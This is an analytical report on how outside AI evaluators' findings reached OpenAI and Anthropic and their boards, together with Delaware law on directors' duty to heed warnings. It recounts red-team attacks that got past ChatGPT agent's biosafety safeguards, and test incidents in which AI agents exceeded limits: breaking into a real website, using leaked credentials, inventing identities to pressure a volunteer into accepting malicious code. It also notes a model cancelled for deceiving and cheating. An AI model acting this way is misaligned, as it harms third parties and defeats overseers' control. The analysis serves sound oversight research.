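OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, on 17 July 2025. Two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, had early access. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May, and they met about once a week. OpenAI gave UK AISI access to prototypes of the safeguards, to models with some protections removed, and to the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for dangerous content. UK AISI would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and UK AISI would try again.

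OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the government testers found seven universal attacks over four rounds. A universal attack is a single method that gets past the safeguards for many different dangerous requests. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to send the updated system back for testing, so it seems to have released the product before the testers had checked the latest fixes.

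Other outsiders tested the biological safeguards. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours of testing. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring, which could become a single point of failure, but thought the agent was more resistant than comparable models. Sixteen specialists with biosafety-related PhDs submitted 179 sets of conversations, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before the release, OpenAI either fixed the problem in each of those 16 or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.

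CAISI found two security flaws while testing the released product, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then found it could get past those protections by also hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported this immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

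These details come from OpenAI, which also reported that UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports by September 2025. Some led to changes in the product, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the filters.

The SAG, OpenAI's internal advisory group, took part in the release decision. It recommended treating the agent as having High biological capability, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent had reached that level. It later read an internal report on the safeguards and found them sufficient. That report presumably described the government testers' attacks, so the SAG probably learned of the testers' findings, but through company staff.

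### Recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI had to find the dangers of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, because it cannot patch or recall a model once it is on other people's computers. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible. The outside reviewers METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity organisation) and Daniel Kang (a computer scientist) looked for weaknesses in this method.

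The reviewers read an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, questioned the researchers for an hour, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high urgency. For instance, it trained the model on more examples of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and added a new test of that skill using material not available online.

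OpenAI explained why it had turned down the other three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted every test to let the model make several attempts and keep the best. OpenAI had already done some of this and expected little further gain from repeating all the tests.
- Another recommendation was to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of how well a model corrects laboratory procedures, in deciding whether a model was dangerous, because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI thought the test measured something its others missed, and considered a wider change to its criteria out of scope for this release.
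- The third was to estimate how well closed models would score if an open model filled in the answers they refused to give. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered the harmless stand-in questions in nearly all its tests, so the comparison would reveal little about truly malicious requests.

These answers are reasonable, but the second matters more than it may appear to, because keeping or dropping ProtocolQA could affect whether a model counted as High. METR (2025) noted that o3, an earlier OpenAI model close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. However, the retrained gpt-oss also scored below the experts on the new laboratory test, so dropping ProtocolQA might not have changed the result.

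METR's account broadly agrees with OpenAI's. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and sent them to OpenAI's researchers and the SAG. It counted eight as implemented and understood OpenAI to have counted nine. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which METR considered only partly met. OpenAI first answered that it made a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had internal thresholds set in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

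OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions about tests and ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and the suggestions had to be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model's weights. The SAG then concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and the release went ahead. The review improved the evidence for that decision, but its scope did not allow the reviewers to argue against the release.

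METR published its review in October, 11 weeks after the release and with OpenAI's approval. METR had discussed the missing criteria by comparing the draft and published versions of the paper, and OpenAI asked it to remove that comparison. METR said its conclusions did not change.

### Incidents during outside cyber tests

In the summer of 2026, two outside evaluators told OpenAI that its models had acted on the real internet during their tests. The testing firm Irregular reported the first incident on 29 July. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in its set-up connected them. Its fictional target also happened to share a name with a real website. According to OpenAI (2026), a model broke into that website through a basic security flaw, then found and used login details for it.

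UK AISI told OpenAI about the second incident on 3 August. The institute had set AI agents to attack simulated networks and given them internet access so that they could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 actions outside the intended limits, in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of them. In the worst case, it invented identities to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

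OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run. It used a login credential that another company's agent had left in public, and it registered accounts with outside services. It also tried to make a server in the test environment reachable from the internet, but the set-up failed.

OpenAI and UK AISI agree on the main facts and on the institute's share of the blame. The institute had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and its monitoring was not designed to watch the tests as they ran. In some runs, faulty instructions also led an agent to believe it could not complete the task within the rules. But UK AISI says that agents sometimes broke the limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistakes do not fully explain their behaviour.

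UK AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it on 28 July, but did not tell OpenAI until six days later, after reviewing the test runs. OpenAI published its account the next day. The institute announced tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring, and planned an independent review by METR. OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including when to allow internet access, when to stop a test and how to report and escalate incidents.

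The clearest changes were to the tests. OpenAI did not announce any change to GPT-5.6 Sol or delay a release, and its statement does not mention the SSC or any other oversight body. The company's new escalation process could include a route to the SSC, or it could stop with security staff.

Reports like these are awkward for an evaluator because it has to admit its own mistakes while warning about the model. A developer that wants to play down the model's behaviour can blame how the evaluator ran the test. OpenAI thanked both organisations and published their findings, which should make the next evaluator more willing to come forward.

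### Delays and cancellations in 2026

GPT-5.5 is the closest 2026 example of a government tester being involved in a change before release. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, and that outside red-teamers it had organised confirmed the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test that final version, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

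The red-teamers' results are some evidence that the fix worked. But OpenAI had organised their campaign, and a government institute with its own methods might have found something they missed. If UK AISI needed another week, a committee with power over releases could have delayed the launch, which an engineer at OpenAI probably could not have done.

The better-documented delays of 2026 seem to have followed the companies' own tests, as OpenAI's slowdown of Astra did in August. In September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond its task, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). Internal testing found the problems,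 according to a Wall Street Journal article cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for this but objects to a private company making such a decision alone. The decision at least shows that a company will sometimes abandon a planned release over the kind of behaviour Apollo found in Claude Opus 4. An outside evaluator who raised the same concern might have got the same result, but OpenAI did not have to rely on anyone else's evidence.

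In November Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks and limited staff use of it. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei as explaining that the company's filters against misuse were not yet good enough for a more capable model. He did not rule out a longer delay if progress was still unsatisfactory in January. He also announced that METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working inside the company with "employee-like access". Outsiders may therefore have contributed to the decision, though Amodei attributed it to the company's own findings.

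Outside findings do not always delay a release. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that UK AISI found the model went beyond its task in a minority of cases, even when the institute had stated the limits clearly. Some of these actions were simulated attacks on software that other people depend on. OpenAI released the model in September. It may have had good reasons to accept the remaining risk, but UK AISI's finding makes it harder to blame the summer's incident mainly on vague instructions.

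### What the record shows about boards

The table compares the main cases.

| Finding | Who received it | What changed | How quickly | Oversight body involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception by an early Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Anthropic released a later version | Unclear | Unclear |
| Seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent's safeguards | OpenAI's technical staff | OpenAI patched all seven | Over four rounds of testing | The SAG reviewed the safeguards |
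| Two security flaws in ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | OpenAI fixed the flaws | Within one business day | OpenAI names none |
| Weaknesses in the gpt-oss tests | OpenAI's researchers and the SAG | OpenAI acted on 11 of 22 recommendations | Before the release | The SAG reviewed the improved tests |
| Agents acting on the real internet | OpenAI | Evaluators stopped the tests, and OpenAI promised a review | UK AISI contained its incident within about an hour | OpenAI names none |

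The SAG, which consists of OpenAI staff, is the only oversight body known to have played a part in any of these cases. There is no clear evidence that a board or a trust acted on any of the findings.

This doesn't prove that none did, because system cards rarely explain how directors reached a decision. OpenAI's section on ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards summarizes a longer internal report. The SSC could have read the full report and insisted that OpenAI address the seven attacks before the launch, without the company mentioning it in the card. The public learned of the two delays the committee requested only because its chair testified in court.

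Anthropic's trustees may also have known about Apollo's advice, since under earlier versions of its policy the company gave them reports before a release. But Apollo's work was part of a new pilot assessment of the model's behaviour, so those reports may not have covered it.

The lack of any mention is still weak evidence that the committee made no demand. OpenAI named the SAG in both of its 2025 cards, perhaps partly to show that it had been careful, and a demand from an independent committee would have shown this even better. But the committee keeps its proceedings confidential, which could easily explain the omission.

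### Would a board have helped?

These cases lend some support to the idea that evaluators rarely need a board. CAISI needed to reach someone who could repair two security flaws, and did so within a day. Asking directors for permission first would only have left users exposed for longer. UK AISI's weekly meetings with OpenAI's engineers probably did more for the biological safeguards than a presentation to the SSC would have. Most outside findings may well be like these, so companies should not make evaluators go through a committee to report them.

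But OpenAI had little reason to resist these findings. A security flaw in a released product embarrasses the company and endangers its customers, and OpenAI's engineers could fix this one without withdrawing the product. The gpt-oss reviewers made suggestions that OpenAI could carry out in a few weeks. A tester who wants a company to abandon a release is asking it to give up much more, and the engineer who receives her report usually has no power to make that decision.

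Suppose an evaluator finds that a model lies about its work in one task out of 50, and nobody knows how to fix this without retraining it from scratch. Her point of contact may agree with her whole report but have no power over the launch. If the chief executive wants to go ahead, a good relationship with the engineers won't help her. She needs to reach a person or committee that can stop the release.

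There is little evidence of how either company would treat an evaluator who opposed a finished model that its executives wanted to release. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 comes closest, but Anthropic already agreed that the early snapshot behaved badly and still had time to change it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports also ended in agreement.

The published cases also probably make the companies look more responsive than they are. OpenAI has more reason to publicise a flaw it fixed in a day than a warning it rejected. An evaluator whose contract requires approval before publication may be unable to disclose the rejection herself. Even a long list of fixes would therefore not show how many other warnings had failed.

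The gpt-oss review is a smaller example of working-level contact failing to settle a request. OpenAI's researchers accepted most of METR's urgent suggestions about their experiments, but METR also wanted to know what result would make OpenAI classify a model as High, and how the company had chosen that standard. OpenAI may have worried about revealing sensitive details of its tests, or its researchers may have lacked the authority to share them. The SSC could have required the company to show its thresholds to reviewers in confidence. METR was still asking for outside scrutiny of the thresholds when it published its review in October 2025.

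## What Delaware law expects of directors who have been warned

Company staff dealt with most of the faults that outside evaluators have found in AI models, and the directors may never have heard of many of them. Whether directors knew can matter in court, because Delaware's courts can hold them personally liable if they knowingly ignore a serious warning and, according to Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, almost all the leading AI developers are Delaware corporations. Ordinary employees who ignore the same warning don't usually face that risk.

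### The duty of oversight

Directors' duty of oversight comes from a 1996 decision about the healthcare company Caremark by Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. *Algorithmic Oversight* (Matera, 2026) explains that directors can be liable if they never set up a reasonable system for reporting risks to them, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it or to respond to serious warnings, which lawyers call red flags.

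In both situations, the plaintiff must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) stresses that even gross negligence is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

Suppose a tester tells her point of contact that a model's safeguards against biological misuse fail. He disagrees and files her report without passing it on. The model later helps someone make a pathogen, and the company loses billions of dollars. Its stockholders cannot say that the directors ignored the warning, because the directors never received it. They would have to argue that the directors knowingly left the company without a proper reporting system, which is hard to show if a safety committee was getting regular briefings. If the tester had written to that committee,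 the stockholders could show the court her dated letter.

### Contaminated ice cream

*Marchand v. Barnhill* arose from a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people who had eaten Blue Bell ice cream. The Court of Chancery dismissed a stockholder's suit against the directors, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it in 2019. Food safety was the company's most important legal risk, yet according to the complaint the board had no committee for it, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming reports before the deaths but gave the board only favourable information.

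The directors argued that government inspectors already visited the plants. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), the court replied that complying with regulations did not show that the board itself monitored food safety. The court held only that the case could continue. It took the stockholder's detailed allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, and did not find that the directors had broken their duty.

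The Blue Bell case went to trial in February 2026, and the judge, Nathan Cook, took a close interest in warnings from an important customer, the US Army, about sanitation in the company's plants. In closing arguments in July, the directors' lawyer said that managers had reported on food safety to the board, though those reports may have left out the Army's concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026). Cook asked whether "loose, unwritten expectations" that let managers choose what to report could satisfy the directors' duty. He had not ruled by mid-August.

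Much like an outside evaluator, the Army told the company what was wrong but had no control over whether the directors heard about it. If Cook decides that the board needed firmer rules, AI companies whose staff choose which outside findings to pass on to directors will have reason to adopt firmer rules too.

### Two Boeing cases

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, applied *Marchand* to the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. She found that, on the stockholders' account, safety concerns had no regular way to reach Boeing's directors. Complaints went to an internal Safety Review Board, which had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a senior engineer at the 737 MAX factory wrote to the head of the programme that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aeroplane. Some warnings like his reached senior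 management, but none reached the board.

After the first crash, the chief executive took a week to contact the directors and then assured them the fleet was safe. They did not press him for more information. Zurn counted his reports against the directors because he chose when to send them and they were one-sided.

The judge in the Boeing case let the stockholders pursue the directors for having no reporting system and for ignoring the red flag raised by the first crash. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue them. The case settled before any court ruled on liability. Under the settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety.

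Stockholders sued again after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a Boeing jet in January 2024. This time, the board had discussed aeroplane safety at every meeting. The new committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 and received reports on recent incidents, faulty parts and employees' complaints. In August 2026 the same judge reached the opposite result and dismissed the case (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The directors had heard a great deal about manufacturing problems and management's efforts to fix them, but nothing that warned of continuing illegality or a serious disaster.

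### What counts as a red flag

*Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), a summary of the second ruling by the law firm Debevoise, explains that a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company. It must also be closely related to the harm that follows, and the directors must have consciously ignored it.

Many outside evaluators' findings would fail this test by the time they reached a board. A line in a briefing that testers "found some weaknesses in the safeguards" describes a general risk that managers are working on, much like Boeing's reports on faulty parts. Directors would find it much harder to treat a letter as routine if it told them that the biological safeguards failed in nine attempts out of ten, that the tester thinks the model unsafe to release and that managers disagree. But even that letter would probably not support a claim if the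 model later caused a different kind of harm, such as a cyberattack.

### Applying the duty to AI companies

No court has settled how the duty applies to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanford Law School's post on self-improving AI systems reports that nobody had yet brought a case over them. It argues that for a company whose core product depends on such systems, their safety could be as critical as food safety was to Blue Bell. The argument seems reasonable for all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, since AI models are almost their entire business.

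The comparison is imperfect because Blue Bell and Boeing sold physical products under long-established safety laws, and Delaware's courts have not automatically extended *Marchand* to software risks. They dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software hackers had used to break into thousands of customers' networks, because the stockholders had not shown bad faith. New laws may narrow the difference. California can fine a large developer for violating its own published safety framework, so a warning that a developer is doing this may now be a warning that it is breaking the law.

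In a second article, *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera (2026) argues that AI does not raise the standard for directors. He is writing about companies that use AI to monitor their own risks. But he expects courts to ask, among other things, whether "escalation pathways were meaningfully designed", and that question is also relevant to AI developers.

Both companies' directors could probably defeat a claim that they had no reporting system, because OpenAI has the SSC and Anthropic sends its board each Risk Report. A claim that directors ignored a particular warning is more plausible. In 2026, for example, OpenAI was briefing the SSC on the Hugging Face attack by 21 July, two months before another agent got past restrictions on internet access. If that second escape had cost the company billions, stockholders could have made a serious argument that the July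 attack was a red flag, because the two events were similar. But OpenAI had paused some training and promised new controls in between, so a court would probably see an imperfect response made in good faith. The directors' defense would be weaker if an evaluator had written to them in August that the new controls would not work and they had never asked management about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations. Delaware's statute requires their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public benefit. A director who delays a profitable model after a warning therefore has strong legal support, especially at OpenAI, whose agreements with two attorneys general require directors to disregard stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions. But the statute gives the public no right to sue.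 Only stockholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less, can sue over how directors balance these interests.

Fan and Nguyen, who examined governance at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose a law requiring AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. Delaware law does not currently require such a committee, although Boeing's lack of one counted against its directors in 2021. The proposed law would give outside evaluators a committee to approach at every AI start-up, but they would still need a right to approach it.

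### Directors, trustees and council members

The legal effect of a warning depends on who receives it.

| Who receives the warning | Legal position | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the company | Owes the duty of oversight | The company, or stockholders on its behalf |
| Nonprofit director on the SSC | Owes duties to the OpenAI Foundation and its mission | Mainly the attorneys general |
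| LTBT trustee | Owes duties under a trust agreement that is not public | Unclear |
| Company officer | Must raise red flags in her own area with the board | The company, or stockholders on its behalf |
| Other member of an internal council | Ordinarily owes no duty of oversight | Her employer, as a matter of discipline |

The duty on officers comes from a 2023 decision about McDonald's, and Stanford Law School applies the decision to the executives who design and approve AI systems. This duty could make a council of senior staff more useful to an evaluator than it first appears. If she warns OpenAI's SAG and one of its members is an officer responsible for safety, that officer may have a legal duty to tell the directors, whereas a junior contact has no such duty.

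Most of the SSC's members also sit on the company's board, so a warning to the committee reaches people who owe the company a duty of oversight. They could hardly claim, as company directors, not to know of a danger they had heard about on the committee. Zico Kolter, the chair, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the Foundation has no stockholders who could sue him. Enforcement against him would depend mainly on state officials, who would first have to learn of the warning.

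A warning to Anthropic's trust does not count as a warning to its board, because the trustees are not directors. The trustees could pass the warning on, or replace directors who disregarded it. An evaluator who wanted her warning to have legal effect would do better to send the directors a copy.

The relevant directors for Google DeepMind are those of its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so it could argue that the safety of an AI model is not critical to the whole company, and a court might hesitate to disagree. The Stanford post argues that this defence would fail for companies whose products all depend on self-improving AI, because one failure could damage every product at once.

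### Who could sue

The law treats the company as the victim of failed oversight, so the claim belongs to it. Directors normally decide whether a company sues, and they are unlikely to sue themselves. A stockholder can bring the claim for the company only by showing, with specific facts, that most of the directors could not judge it fairly, for instance because they might be liable themselves. Any money recovered goes to the company. People injured by a dangerous model would need a different kind of claim.

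An outside evaluator ordinarily could not sue, because she owns no shares. Buying some would damage her independence, and Anthropic forbids its external reviewers to do so. She would matter more as a source of evidence, because stockholders often build these cases from minutes and reports they obtain by demanding company records. A letter from her to the board could be one of the most useful of these records. However, Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) reports that Delaware has passed legislation limiting access to such records, partly in response to the growing number of oversight claims.

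These lawsuits also come after the company has suffered a loss, so they cannot stop a launch that is three days away. But the prospect of being sued may persuade a director to read the evaluator's letter before the launch.

### How much the duty helps an evaluator

Directors who ignore an evaluator are unlikely to lose in court. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called proving bad faith "seemingly insurmountable" and predicted that Blue Bell's directors would win. A company that wants to avoid even this small risk can reincorporate in Texas, where the law presumes that directors act in good faith. But a claim can be expensive even if it doesn't succeed at trial. Oversight claims at Meta and the drug distributor Cencora settled for $190 million and $111 million, and directors who have read about those settlements may be more careful about leaving warnings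 unanswered.

The duty also requires good faith rather than a correct decision. A board that invites the evaluator in, questions her and the managers, records its reasons and releases the model anyway has almost certainly done what the law requires, even if a disaster follows. This rule is sensible because evaluators can be wrong and directors need to be free to disagree with them. The law can therefore make it risky for directors to refuse an evaluator a hearing, but it cannot make them follow her advice.

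More worryingly, the duty may lead companies to tell their directors less. If knowing about a danger exposes directors to lawsuits, a cautious company lawyer might tone down an evaluator's warning before it reaches them. Delaware's decisions discourage the most extreme version of this, because they leave directors safer with plenty of information than with almost none. Directors who deliberately avoid bad news risk a claim that they had no real reporting system. In the door plug case, Wachtell Lipton notes, the court also refused to treat the volume and depth of Boeing's reports as "evidence of disloyalty".

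Subtler filtering is harder to prevent. If directors receive regular, polished reports that leave out the worst outside findings, they can truthfully say that they had a system and followed it, and stockholders would struggle to prove bad faith. Cook's question about managers' discretion concerns this practice, so his ruling may matter more to AI companies than the door plug decision. A right to write directly to the directors, like the one Transluce has at OpenAI, would protect an evaluator from such filtering however Cook rules.
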